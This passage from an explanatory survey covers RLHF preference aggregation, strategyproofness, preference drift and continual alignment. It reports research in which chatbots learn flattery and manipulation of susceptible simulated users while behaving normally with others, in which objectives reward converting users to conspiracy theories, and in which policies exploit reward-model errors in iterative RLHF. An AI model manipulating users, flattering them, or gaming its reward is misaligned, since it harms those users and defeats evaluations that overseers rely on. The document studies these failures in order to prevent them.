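Developers rarely know the groups in advance, so the method infers them. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts all of that person's choices. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The developer has to choose the number of groups. Policy training alternates between estimating each group's average reward and running a PPO update on the reward of the group with the lowest average.

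In a small test, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for two simulated groups. The group that supplied 80% of the comparisons wanted positive reviews, and the other wanted short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short positive ones. This was an easy case because the two groups' preferences didn't conflict.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open chat model, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. The clustering put all the simulated users in the right group after four rounds. With groups of equal size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. The table gives the trained models' win rates against the original Tulu2-7B for three pairs of groups, with the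 majority (or first) group's figure listed first.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The last row makes MaxMin-RLHF look better than it should. MaxMin-RLHF trained its reward models on equal numbers of users from each group, so the fair comparison is with the middle row, where the second group gains 2 to 8 points. The tests used only 50 prompts, so a difference of 2 or 3 points could easily be due to chance.

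The method also has to compare rewards between groups, but Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores can make the other group count as worst off throughout training.

Even when rewards are comparable across groups, a small group can determine the outcome. Suppose 99% of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.2, while the other 1% value A at 0.1 and B at 0.3. Without a KL penalty, the max-min policy gives A only 10% of the time, and every user gets an average of 0.28. Compared with always getting A, each user in the small group gains 0.18 and every other user loses 0.72. The policy would be the same if the small group were one user in a million, because the objective does not depend on group size.

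In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in real preferences, which they estimated from 2,387 people's choices between chatbot answers. They maximised average welfare while setting a floor under each person's welfare. Without the floor, some people did worse than if the model had chosen between answers at random. Raising the floor fixed this but lowered the average, and most of that loss came from accommodating a small number of people. A moderate floor is less extreme than max-min, which amounts to setting the floor as high as everyone can reach. It gives extra weight only to people who would otherwise fall below it, and the developer can decide how much average welfare to give up to protect them.

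### Different answers for different groups

A model given information about its users can avoid part of this conflict by answering them differently. Ramesh and colleagues (2024) proposed a version of DPO that takes a group label as input and minimises the largest training loss among the groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, object that a group with a smaller loss can still be far from the best result available to it. They want every group to do nearly as well as it could with a policy of its own.

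People can belong to several groups at once, so a developer can't simply run Nash learning separately for each group. A young parent who works from home, for example, belongs to at least three groups but can get only one answer. Training a separate policy for every combination of K groups could require up to 2^K policies, or 1,024 for ten groups, and many would have almost no data.

Brodkey and colleagues' method, *groupwise learning from human feedback* (GLHF), handles a single prompt with a fixed list of candidate answers. It keeps one distribution over the answers for each group, along with a weight, and gives each user a weighted average of the distributions for all the groups she belongs to. Each user makes one comparison during training. In the more efficient version, one answer comes from her current distribution π and the other is a random alternative. The winner a and the loser b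 then get the scores

$$g_a=\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)+\pi(b)},\qquad g_b=-\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(a)+\pi(b)}.$$

An unexpected win therefore counts for more. If the policy produces *a* with probability 0.2 and *b* with probability 0.6, and *a* wins, then *a* scores +0.75 and *b* scores −0.25. Every group the user belongs to moves its distribution towards the winner, within a KL limit around the reference policy. A group's weight goes up if its distribution would have scored above zero on average for that comparison. The final policy averages the policies from all rounds.

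With enough data, no fixed distribution of answers can beat this policy by much on average within any group. The possible margin shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of users sampled from the group, and the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Applying Gölz and colleagues' argument to each group then limits each group's distortion to D(β), the best possible guarantee for a single policy that serves everyone. A group's distortion can be much lower, approaching 1 if its members share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows the policy to always give it.

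Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using one simulated comparison from each person for training. They defined six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The figures below are average distortions for the worst-off group in each run.

| Policy | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
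| GLHF | 1.08 |
| Random coffee, no training | 1.12 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

The two methods that served everyone the same policy raised average welfare but lowered it for several subgroups. The worst-off group would have done better with a random coffee. GLHF's advantage over a random coffee is small, partly because the KL limit also applies to the ideal policy in the calculation. The simulated comparisons always followed the ratings, so β was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee. With β = 4, the figures for GLHF and Nash learning were similar, at 1.09 and 1.27. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 took the viewpoint of different personas to rate six explanations of why the sky is blue. The worst-group distortion was 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for Nash learning.

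The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at about a tenth of the ratings. A developer would have to make the same kind of choice and know which group each user belongs to. If group membership doesn't predict what people want, the guarantee is no better than for a single policy. If it predicts only a little, some users get answers that suit other people of their age or gender but not them. The policies in the two experiments only chose among four coffees or six prepared answers, and neither experiment trained a language model to write.

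### Inferring each user's preferences

Developers can avoid naming groups by learning each user's preferences from a few of that user's choices. Poddar and colleagues (2024) introduced *variational preference learning* for this purpose. An encoder reads a user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution q over a vector z, which summarises what the user seems to want. The reward model takes z as an extra input. Training adjusts both to maximise

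$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c,z)-r(x,y_r,z)\big)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where p is a fixed distribution shared by all users. The first term rewards correct predictions of the user's choices. The KL term discourages the encoder from drawing strong conclusions about a user without good evidence. Someone who has twice picked the firmer letter would get a broad distribution over z, and someone who has done so twenty times a narrower one. The system can also use this uncertainty to decide which comparison to ask for next. In experiments on simulated control tasks and on language datasets that represented users with different preferences, the method predicted choices better than a single reward model did.

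Newer methods leave the language model unchanged and personalise its answers during generation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, start from a list of attributes such as "emotional", "concise" and "technical". To score an answer for one attribute, they give a small language model two versions of its instructions, one of which tells it to be, say, an emotional assistant. The score a_i(y) is the logarithm of how much more probable the answer becomes under the emotional version. The user's weight for the attribute then follows directly from her past choices:

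$$p_i\;\propto\;\sum_{\text{comparisons}}\big[a_i(y_c)-a_i(y_r)\big].$$

If the answers she chose were mostly more concise than the ones she rejected, conciseness gets a positive weight. Writing h for the scores that the large model gives to each possible next token, h₀ for the small model's scores under its basic instructions and h_i for its scores under attribute i, the system samples from

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(h+\frac{1}{\eta}\sum_i p_i\,(h_i-h_0)\Big).$$

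This needs no training, but with the seven attributes Kim and colleagues used, the small model has to run eight times for every token.

The formula for the weights is cruder than a fitted reward model. Kim and colleagues derive it from the Bradley–Terry likelihood, but the derivation is exact only for a single comparison. With several, the formula lets one lopsided comparison outweigh many close ones, and it counts overlapping attributes such as "emotional" and "empathetic" twice. But its simplicity seems to help when data is scarce. In one test, Drift predicted 70% of a user's choices from 50 examples and did better than an ordinary reward model trained on 500.

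Fifty examples is still a lot to ask of a user. In PRISM, a dataset of real people's preferences between chatbot answers, the average user supplied about 20. Kim and colleagues tested on six users who had supplied more than 50.

Personalisation can also amount to flattery. If a user tends to choose answers that agree with him, an accurate model of his preferences will reward the chatbot for agreeing with him. OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows that rewarding users' approval can lead to sycophancy even without a separate reward for each user. Named attributes help somewhat, because a developer can leave "flattering" off the list, although related attributes such as "encouraging" may bring back some of the flattery. Variational preference learning has no list of named attributes to edit.

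Some questions need one answer for everyone. Two tenants can each have the letter they prefer, but a hospital cannot allocate the same kidney according to each patient's preferences. A chatbot also needs one set of rules about what it will help people do to one another, because the people affected are often not the ones using it.

### Agreeing on a text first

People who disagree on questions like these can try to settle their disagreement in words before any training. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 US adults to help write rules for a chatbot. The sample was roughly representative of the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252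 votes.

Polis sorts participants into groups according to their votes, and the researchers favoured statements with high agreement in every group. The platform measures this by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, which it adjusts for small numbers of votes. Without that adjustment, a statement with 90% support in one group and 40% in another scores 0.36, while one with 65% support in both scores higher, at 0.42. The product behaves much like Wang and colleagues' transformed rewards, which favour answers that are good on every objective.

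The researchers removed duplicates, merged similar statements and reworded the results as principles for training. About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution, using a model to judge outputs against the principles. The two models performed about equally on language and mathematics tests, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions.

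Participants in that project never had to answer one another's objections. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) built a system for doing this, the "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in small groups write down their opinions on a question of British public policy, and a language model drafts many candidate statements for the group. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a simulated election based on these rankings picks the winner. Participants criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised one in the same way. The system thus uses personalised reward models to find a single statement that the group can agree on.

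The experiments involved 5,734 participants. They preferred the system's statements to ones written by human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The mediators were other participants with a financial incentive to write well, not professionals. Participants' views moved closer together during the process. The revised statements gave weight to dissenting opinions while keeping to the majority's position. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population gave similar results.

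None of this trained a chatbot to follow the agreed statements. People who agree on a principle can also disagree about how to apply it. Two tenants might both endorse the principle that letters should be firm but courteous, then disagree about almost every letter, leaving whoever applies the principle to decide between them. The organisers also have a lot of power over the outcome because they choose the participants and the questions, and in Anthropic's case they also edited the statements.

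### Annotators who misreport

All the methods so far take people's answers at face value, but an annotator who cares how the model behaves can gain by exaggerating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that can be applied to letters to a landlord. One annotator values only firmness and the other values only courtesy. Letter A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while letter B scores 0.75 on firmness and 0 on courtesy. If both annotators are honest, a method that maximises total utility picks A, with a total of 1 against 0.75 for B.

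Suppose the first annotator pretends to dislike courtesy as much as she likes firmness, by always choosing the ruder of two equally firm letters. Her reported utilities are 0 for A and 0.75 for B. The totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the method picks B. Her true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other annotator's falls from 0.5 to 0.

The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, because a method that protects the worst-off gives people a reason to appear worse off than they are. The first annotator now appears badly off under letter A, so the policy gives B 40% of the time to equalise the reported utilities. Her true utility becomes 0.6, and the other annotator's drops to 0.3.

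Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, one dishonest annotator can destroy nearly all the welfare that a method for maximising average utility would otherwise deliver. She does this by claiming strong feelings about a feature that nobody really cares about. If that feature separates her favourite answer from everyone else's, her exaggeration can outweigh all the honest preferences.

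A method is *strategyproof* if no annotator can do better by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method for k annotators can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited data. They show that such a method could also serve as a strategyproof voting rule. By a theorem of Gibbard and Satterthwaite, that rule would have to either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Welfare is then low if everyone else disagrees with that voter, or if both options are worthless.

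Their own method avoids this result by assuming that a policy can adjust every feature of its answers independently, for example by becoming firmer without becoming any less courteous. It is called the *pessimistic median of MLEs*, where an MLE is a maximum-likelihood estimate:

1. Fit a separate set of reward weights to each annotator's comparisons, with a margin of error around each set.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators instead of the mean.
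3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins of error.

The median limits what an annotator can gain by exaggerating. Suppose three annotators give courtesy weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. If the third claims a weight of 100 instead, the median is still 0.4. She can change it only by reporting less than 0.4, which moves it further from the 0.9 she wants.

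Estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie, which shrinks like √(d/n) for d features and n comparisons per annotator. If everyone is honest, the policy's shortfall from the best average utility is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy's answers. Adding annotators reduces the first term but increases the second. To double the number of annotators without increasing the second term, a developer needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

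The first term also relies on the median approaching the mean as more annotators join, which does not happen when preferences are lopsided. If 20% of people give courtesy a weight of 1 and the rest give it −0.1, the mean is 0.12 but the median is −0.1. The policy would then avoid courtesy, even though people on average want it. The median is hard to manipulate because it ignores how strongly people feel, but this also means that a minority with strong preferences can lose out.

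### What strategyproofness costs in practice

Wojtowicz and colleagues measured this disadvantage with another strategyproof rule, the *random dictatorship*. For each choice between two answers, the system picks a person at random and chooses as that person would. Exaggerating a preference doesn't help, because only its direction matters. The system doesn't need a separate model for each person, because a single model that chooses randomly with the right probabilities can give everyone exactly or very nearly the same average welfare.

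The average benefit lost under random dictatorship depends on how evenly people are divided. Suppose everyone gains 1 from the answer they prefer and loses 1 from the other. If 80% prefer the first answer, always giving it yields an average of 0.6. Random dictatorship gives it only 80% of the time and yields 0.36, a loss of 40%. With a 60–40 split, the loss is 80%. In the worst case, where a few people feel strongly and a large majority mildly disagree, the loss can approach 100%.

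On four real datasets, the losses compared with the best average welfare were much smaller than that.

| Choices about | Welfare lost |
|---|---|
| Who should get a donated kidney | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% |
| Whom a self-driving car should save | 41.8% |

The losses were smallest where majorities were largest. But the rule spread welfare more evenly across people than average-utility maximisation or ordinary RLHF did when choices were nearly deterministic. The figures depend on preferences that the researchers estimated from each person's choices, assuming that utility is a weighted sum of features. The largest loss, in the self-driving car dilemmas, is the least reliable figure because the estimates there predicted only 60% of held-out choices.

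Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that pooled RLHF is strategyproof if annotators are perfectly consistent and the training questions match those in use. They assume that the model faces two options and picks each with the probability the reward model predicts, so an option with 60% support wins 60% of the time. In the example of five people and three colours, the policy instead always gives the highest-scoring answer, so two voters could change the winner by lying about green to alter the ranking. RLHF with a weak KL penalty is closer to the colour example, so optimising harder for the reward also gives annotators more reason to misreport.

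## Objectives that change over time

The methods for combining preferences treat them as fixed, but what counts as a good answer can change in three ways. People's preferences can drift. For example, tenants who once wanted the whole deposit procedure explained may later want only the letter. Developers can revise the objective, for instance by deciding that the chatbot must no longer draft threats. The chatbot can also change what people want, perhaps by siding so warmly with a tenant that she starts to want a fight.

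Training on newer feedback is a sensible response to drift, but it can go wrong in the other two cases. The newer comparisons may include no examples of an old rule that the developer still wants to keep. If the chatbot caused the change in preferences, training on the newer comparisons teaches it to satisfy a preference that it created.

### Change or inconsistency?

A person who answers the same question differently a week later may have changed her mind or may just be inconsistent. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these apart by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and drinks per day before diagnosis. Each session had 60 choices, and participants could complete up to five sessions over about two weeks. Of the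 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

Six of the choices came up twice in every session, in shuffled order so that participants would not recognise them. On average, between 6% and 20% of a participant's answers to a repeated choice differed from her usual answer. The figure was higher for choices with more trade-offs.

Inconsistency alone could produce these numbers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an evaluator with fixed preferences might pick patient A 80% of the time and patient B the other 20%, however long the study runs. She would also change her answer more often on hard choices, because the two utilities are close. Her answers would therefore show the same link with difficulty that Keswani and colleagues take as evidence that the changes are more than random noise.

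Their other measure looks for changes in the rule a person seems to follow. They fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions would make the same choice on new pairs of patients. To correct for agreement by chance, they used

$$\text{model stability}=\frac{p_{\text{observed}}-p_{\text{chance}}}{1-p_{\text{chance}}}.$$

If two models agree on 85% of choices and would agree on 50% by chance, the stability is 0.7. A model fitted to 60 inconsistent answers is imprecise, so some disagreement would appear even if nobody changed. Disagreement from imprecision should not depend on the time between sessions, but in the study overall disagreement grew slightly with time. The correlation between stability and elapsed time was only −0.12, which suggests a small systematic change over two weeks.

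Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median of each measure:

| | Stable model | Unstable model |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable answers** | 147 | 49 |
| **Unstable answers** | 55 | 153 |

The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models are the clearest case of inconsistency. They gave many features similar weights each time but wavered on individual choices. The 153 people who were unstable on both measures are harder to classify. The weights they seemed to give each feature shifted a lot between sessions, but they also answered faster than the group of 55, so some may have been careless.

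People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case a developer should probably ignore the change, or they may have worked out what they really thought, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers cannot tell which happened from people's choices alone and need to ask them for their reasons.

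Predicting people's later answers gives better evidence of drift. Noise makes a person hard to predict, but it doesn't make predictions get worse with time. For the 153 people who were unstable on both measures, a model trained on one session made more errors the further ahead it predicted. This trend was statistically significant for three of the four sessions used for training. The increase was smaller for everyone else.

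Two weeks of hypothetical choices can't reveal the slower changes that matter most for a chatbot. People may also revise a judgment because they learn how things turned out. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with eight users. When their trust in a chatbot's answer changed after they had acted on it, it fell more often than it rose.

### Discounting old comparisons

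If preferences really are drifting, the simplest remedy is to give old comparisons less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this in *non-stationary DPO*. Each comparison i has a date t_i, and T is the current period. Writing h_i for the quantity inside the σ of the ordinary DPO loss, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma(h_i),\qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

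Comparisons from the latest period get full weight, those from the period before get weight γ, and the weight is multiplied by γ again for each earlier period. As γ approaches 1, the weights become equal and the method becomes ordinary DPO.

With γ = 0.9, the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on sum to 10, so the total weight never exceeds ten periods' worth of data, however long the history. With a smaller γ, the estimate follows changes faster but relies on fewer comparisons. Suppose 100 users a month compare a full explanation with a bare letter, and the developer uses a discounted average to estimate the share who prefer the letter. If users are about evenly split and the share rises steadily, the errors in percentage points are roughly as follows.

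| γ per month | Random error | Lag if the share rises 2 points a month | Lag if it rises 0.1 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 18 | 0.9 |

With fast drift, γ = 0.5 is clearly best, because at 0.9 the average comparison is nine months old. With slow drift, 0.9 is better. (The random error at 0.9 is that of a plain average over 19 months, not ten, because many old comparisons each still contribute a little.)

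Son and colleagues' analysis has the same two parts, a learning error from limited data and a tracking error from drift. To balance them, they recommend

$$\gamma = 1-\sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}},$$

where d is the number of parameters, T the number of periods, and B a limit on the total distance the true parameters move. With this choice, the trained policy's shortfall shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) for n comparisons, leaving out logarithms. To halve that bound, a developer needs 16 times as much data, whereas the usual rate for fixed preferences requires only four times as much. The analysis covers simple policies based on fixed features, and it assumes that the developer knows B, which is rarely true in practice.

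The exact value of γ may not matter much. In a toy experiment with eight parameters, 100 periods and a total movement of about 3.1, the formula gives γ ≈ 0.94, but final accuracy was about the same for any γ from 0.5 to 0.9. Dropping all comparisons older than a fixed date worked nearly as well, though training took longer to reach the same accuracy.

In the language-model experiments, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters was fine-tuned on datasets with simulated preference drift. In one dataset, answers to survey questions moved gradually from typical American opinions to typical German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Non-stationary DPO predicted more than 60% of current preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to the prompt, so that the model could learn the trend itself, made no meaningful difference.

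In the other datasets, the labels came from one reward model up to some date and from another after it. When the switch was recent and the two reward models disagreed on most pairs, discounting improved accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. When they disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, discounting made little difference in one of the two datasets. With no drift, it did as well as ordinary DPO, so discounting unnecessarily seems to do little harm, at least with thousands of comparisons.

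These tests favour the method somewhat. In the experiments that switched from helpfulness to safety, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. They also measured only how well the trained models ranked pairs of answers, not the quality of what the models wrote.

### New objectives without forgetting

When developers revise an objective, they usually want to change some behaviour and keep the rest. But training on new data tends to degrade what a model learned earlier, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys three families of remedies. Rehearsal mixes old examples into the new training data. Regularisation penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. Architectural methods give each task its own modules and freeze the original model.

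Researchers have adapted these ideas to RLHF:

- **CPPO** (continual PPO) decides how to use each sampled output. It gives some outputs more weight in learning the new preferences and others more weight in preserving the earlier policy's behaviour.
- **COPR** (continual optimal policy regularisation) starts from the exact solution of the penalised objective. It uses that solution to work out what the best policy for each round of preferences would look like, then keeps the current policy near those from earlier rounds. Adjustable multipliers, like the λ in Safe RLHF, set how strongly it does so.
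- **LifeAlign** filters noise out of what the model learned from each round of preferences and merges the result into a longer-term memory. Its loss is designed to stop new preferences from eroding old ones.

All three treat forgetting as a failure. That makes sense if the rounds cover different topics, such as letters to landlords and then tax questions. But if the new preferences contradict the old ones, the model has to forget the old ones. Suppose users chose the full explanation over the bare letter 70% of the time in the old data but only 30% of the time in the new data. In an equal mix of the two, each answer wins half the time, so the reward model scores them the same and the policy learns neither preference. Even if only a fifth of the data is old, the letter's advantage in reward falls to 0.49, from 0.85 with new data alone.

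Discounting by age has the opposite fault, because it also weakens old comparisons that are still valid. Suppose the developer collected comparisons against drafting threats two years ago and has needed none since. At γ = 0.9 per month, each now has 8% of the weight of a new comparison. No newer comparison contradicts them, so a model with unlimited capacity and training could still learn the rule. But in a real model, the same parameters also affect every other kind of letter, and each new comparison about length or tone has about twelve times as much influence on them as each old comparison about threats.

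Chen and colleagues note that continual alignment has to reweight competing past preferences, because not all of them are equally worth keeping. The age of a comparison doesn't show whether it reflects a passing taste or a lasting commitment, so someone has to record which it is. A developer could, for example, discount older comparisons behind a helpfulness reward but not those behind a limit on harm. Developers who train on a written rubric can also edit individual criteria, even during training.

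Someone still has to decide which commitments should last. A rule against helping with threats is an easy case because it protects people other than the user. It is much less clear whether a chatbot should keep recommending a lawyer when most users now skip that advice.

### When the system changes what people want

Standard RLHF has no way to represent a model's influence on the preferences it is trained to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add this with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that moves between states by taking actions and earns rewards from one fixed reward function. A DR-MDP consists of

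$$\langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ \mathcal{T},\ \{R_\theta\}\rangle,$$

where S is the set of states and A the set of actions. Each θ in Θ is a possible state of mind of the person, including any preferences, beliefs or emotions that affect her judgments, and R_θ is the reward function she applies in that state of mind. The transition function 𝒯(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probabilities of the next state and the next state of mind, so an action can change both.

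Suppose a tenant talks to a chatbot twice about her deposit. Each time, the chatbot can help her settle or stoke her anger. She starts out conciliatory, but if it stokes her anger in the first conversation, she becomes combative by the second. When conciliatory, she values help with settling at 1 and stoking at −1. When combative, she values them at 0 and 4, respectively.

| The chatbot's plan | Judged by her conciliatory self | Judged by how she feels each time | Judged by her combative self |
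|---|---|---|---|
| Help her settle both times | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Stoke her anger both times | −2 | 3 | 8 |

"Satisfy her preferences" therefore has no single meaning, because she initially prefers the first plan, but the second plan would change her preferences so that she favored it instead. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

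The middle column adds up how she feels at the time of each conversation, which Carroll and colleagues call *real-time reward*. A recommender system trained on clicks maximises something close to this, since each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He values this at −100 at first, but at +100 once he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Over more than two steps, the best policy for real-time reward is always to convert him, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss.

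This objective also adds scores from two states of mind as if they were on the same scale. If the combative tenant valued stoking at 2 instead of 4, helping her settle would have the higher total. As with rewards for different groups of people, comparisons made within one state of mind can't establish how its scores relate to scores from another.

Judging everything by the person's *initial* reward function removes the incentive to create preferences that are easier to satisfy. Training a reward model once and then optimising against it does roughly the same thing. But this approach can produce *reward lock-in*, where the system acts to preserve the person's original outlook. For example, if a therapy chatbot learns someone's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even though he would otherwise have come to question them.

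The fact that the chatbot created the tenant's combative self is not always a reason to discount that self. Suppose she has let landlords keep her deposits for years, and the chatbot encourages her to believe that she is entitled to the money. All the numbers in the formal model could stay the same, yet many people would now approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right objective sometimes can't be determined from the formal model alone, because it depends on what the states and actions represent.

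"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each one either led to undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice. Optimising over a shorter horizon removes some incentives to influence people, because the system is no longer rewarded for the later effects of that influence, but it can create others.

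Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and argue that people often have no settled preference for a system to leave alone. They cite research in which people judged the same medical treatment differently depending on whether they heard survival rates or death rates. Even asking the question can shape the answer. They propose governing how AI systems influence preferences over time, so that people would endorse the changes on reflection and the changes do not result from manipulation. They point out that schools and public health campaigns also set out to change what people want. Their proposal makes the aim clearer, but someone still has to decide which changes a person would endorse.

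Language models can learn to exploit this kind of influence without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded flattery, deception or encouragement of harmful habits. The chatbots learned to manipulate these users for better ratings. When only a few users were susceptible, the chatbots could learn to recognise them and behave normally with everyone else, so a test on typical users might miss the problem. Safety training and filtering the training data helped in some cases, but in others the manipulation became subtler. Because the users were simulated, the experiments don't show how easily real people would be swayed.

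### Assistants that learn from the past

The opposite risk, lock-in, could affect whole societies if everyone had a personal assistant. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated this with 1,000 pairs of users and assistants. A point V represents the user's values, M is the assistant's estimate of them, and E represents the values that suit current social conditions. At each step,

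$$M_{\text{new}}=(1-\lambda)M+\lambda V,$$
$$V_{\text{new}}=V+\alpha(M-V)+w(E-V)+\text{social influence}+\text{random change}.$$

The assistant learns about the user at a rate λ, and the user learns from experience at a rate w. The parameter α sets how strongly the assistant influences the user's values. Tomašev and colleagues call it "alignment strength", but it does not measure how well the assistant serves the user. The assistant's estimate M is an average of the user's past values, discounted by a factor of 1 − λ per step. The default of λ = 0.1 therefore corresponds to γ = 0.9 in non-stationary DPO.

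If conditions change at a constant speed v, and one ignores social influence and random change, the user's values end up trailing behind by a distance of

$$\frac{1}{w}\Big(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\Big)\,v.$$

With the default w = 0.05, a user without an assistant trails by 20 steps' worth of change. An assistant with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1 doubles this lag to 40, and raising α to 0.5 while keeping λ at 0.1 increases it to 120. If the assistant learns faster, with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the lag is 24. A strong pull adds little lag if the assistant's picture of the user is up to date.

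In another test, after a large, sudden change in conditions, users whose assistants had a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those whose assistants had a strong pull (α = 0.5) stayed badly adapted. These users kept relying on their assistants because, in the model, trust depends on how well the assistant matches the user, and the two still matched when both were out of date in the same way.

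To counter this, Tomašev and colleagues reduced the assistant's pull whenever the user's values were far from E. This alone helped at first, but the assistant still had an outdated picture of the user and pulled her back once its influence returned. Also making the assistant learn faster largely prevented this reversal.

However, the remedy requires the assistant to know E, the values that suit society's current conditions, and people disagree about what those values are. The model also assumes much of its conclusion. In the model, experience always draws users towards better values and assistants only draw them back to old ones, so a stronger pull from assistants is bound to do harm when conditions change. Real chatbots, though, can move people away from their past views. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories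 by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months.

### Retraining on the policy's own outputs

A policy can also influence the reward model that trains it. In *iterative RLHF*, developers retrain the reward model on new comparisons of the current policy's outputs, partly to correct the errors that cause over-optimisation. But the policy determines which outputs people compare, and so what the reward model learns next.

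Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by fitting the new data. A policy that took this response into account would maximise

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\langle \bar g,\ I(x,y)\rangle.$$

Here I(x, y) is the change in the reward model's parameters from adding output y to its training data, and ḡ is the direction of change that would most raise the average score of the policy's outputs. The second term is therefore positive if training on y would make the reward model give the policy's outputs higher scores. Standard training omits this term and treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this can lead to *alignment collapse*, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model and retraining on the resulting outputs reinforces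 them.

The exact term is too expensive to compute for a large model, so they use an approximation. If U is an output's true value and the reward model learns by minimising squared error, the correction is

$$-\kappa\,\big(r(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\|\nabla r(x,y)\|^2,$$

where κ sets its strength and ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters. Overrated outputs get a penalty and underrated ones get a bonus. Suppose a letter that cites the wrong statute scores 0.9 but is worth 0.4, while a more careful letter scores 0.5 and is worth 0.7. If κ‖∇r‖² is 0.6 for both, the adjusted scores are 0.6 and 0.62, and the careful letter comes out slightly ahead.

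In practice nobody knows U, so a second version estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If retraining the reward model lowered a letter's score from 0.9 to 0.7, the letter was probably overrated, so the method lowers its score further. Gauthier and colleagues call the general approach *foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO).

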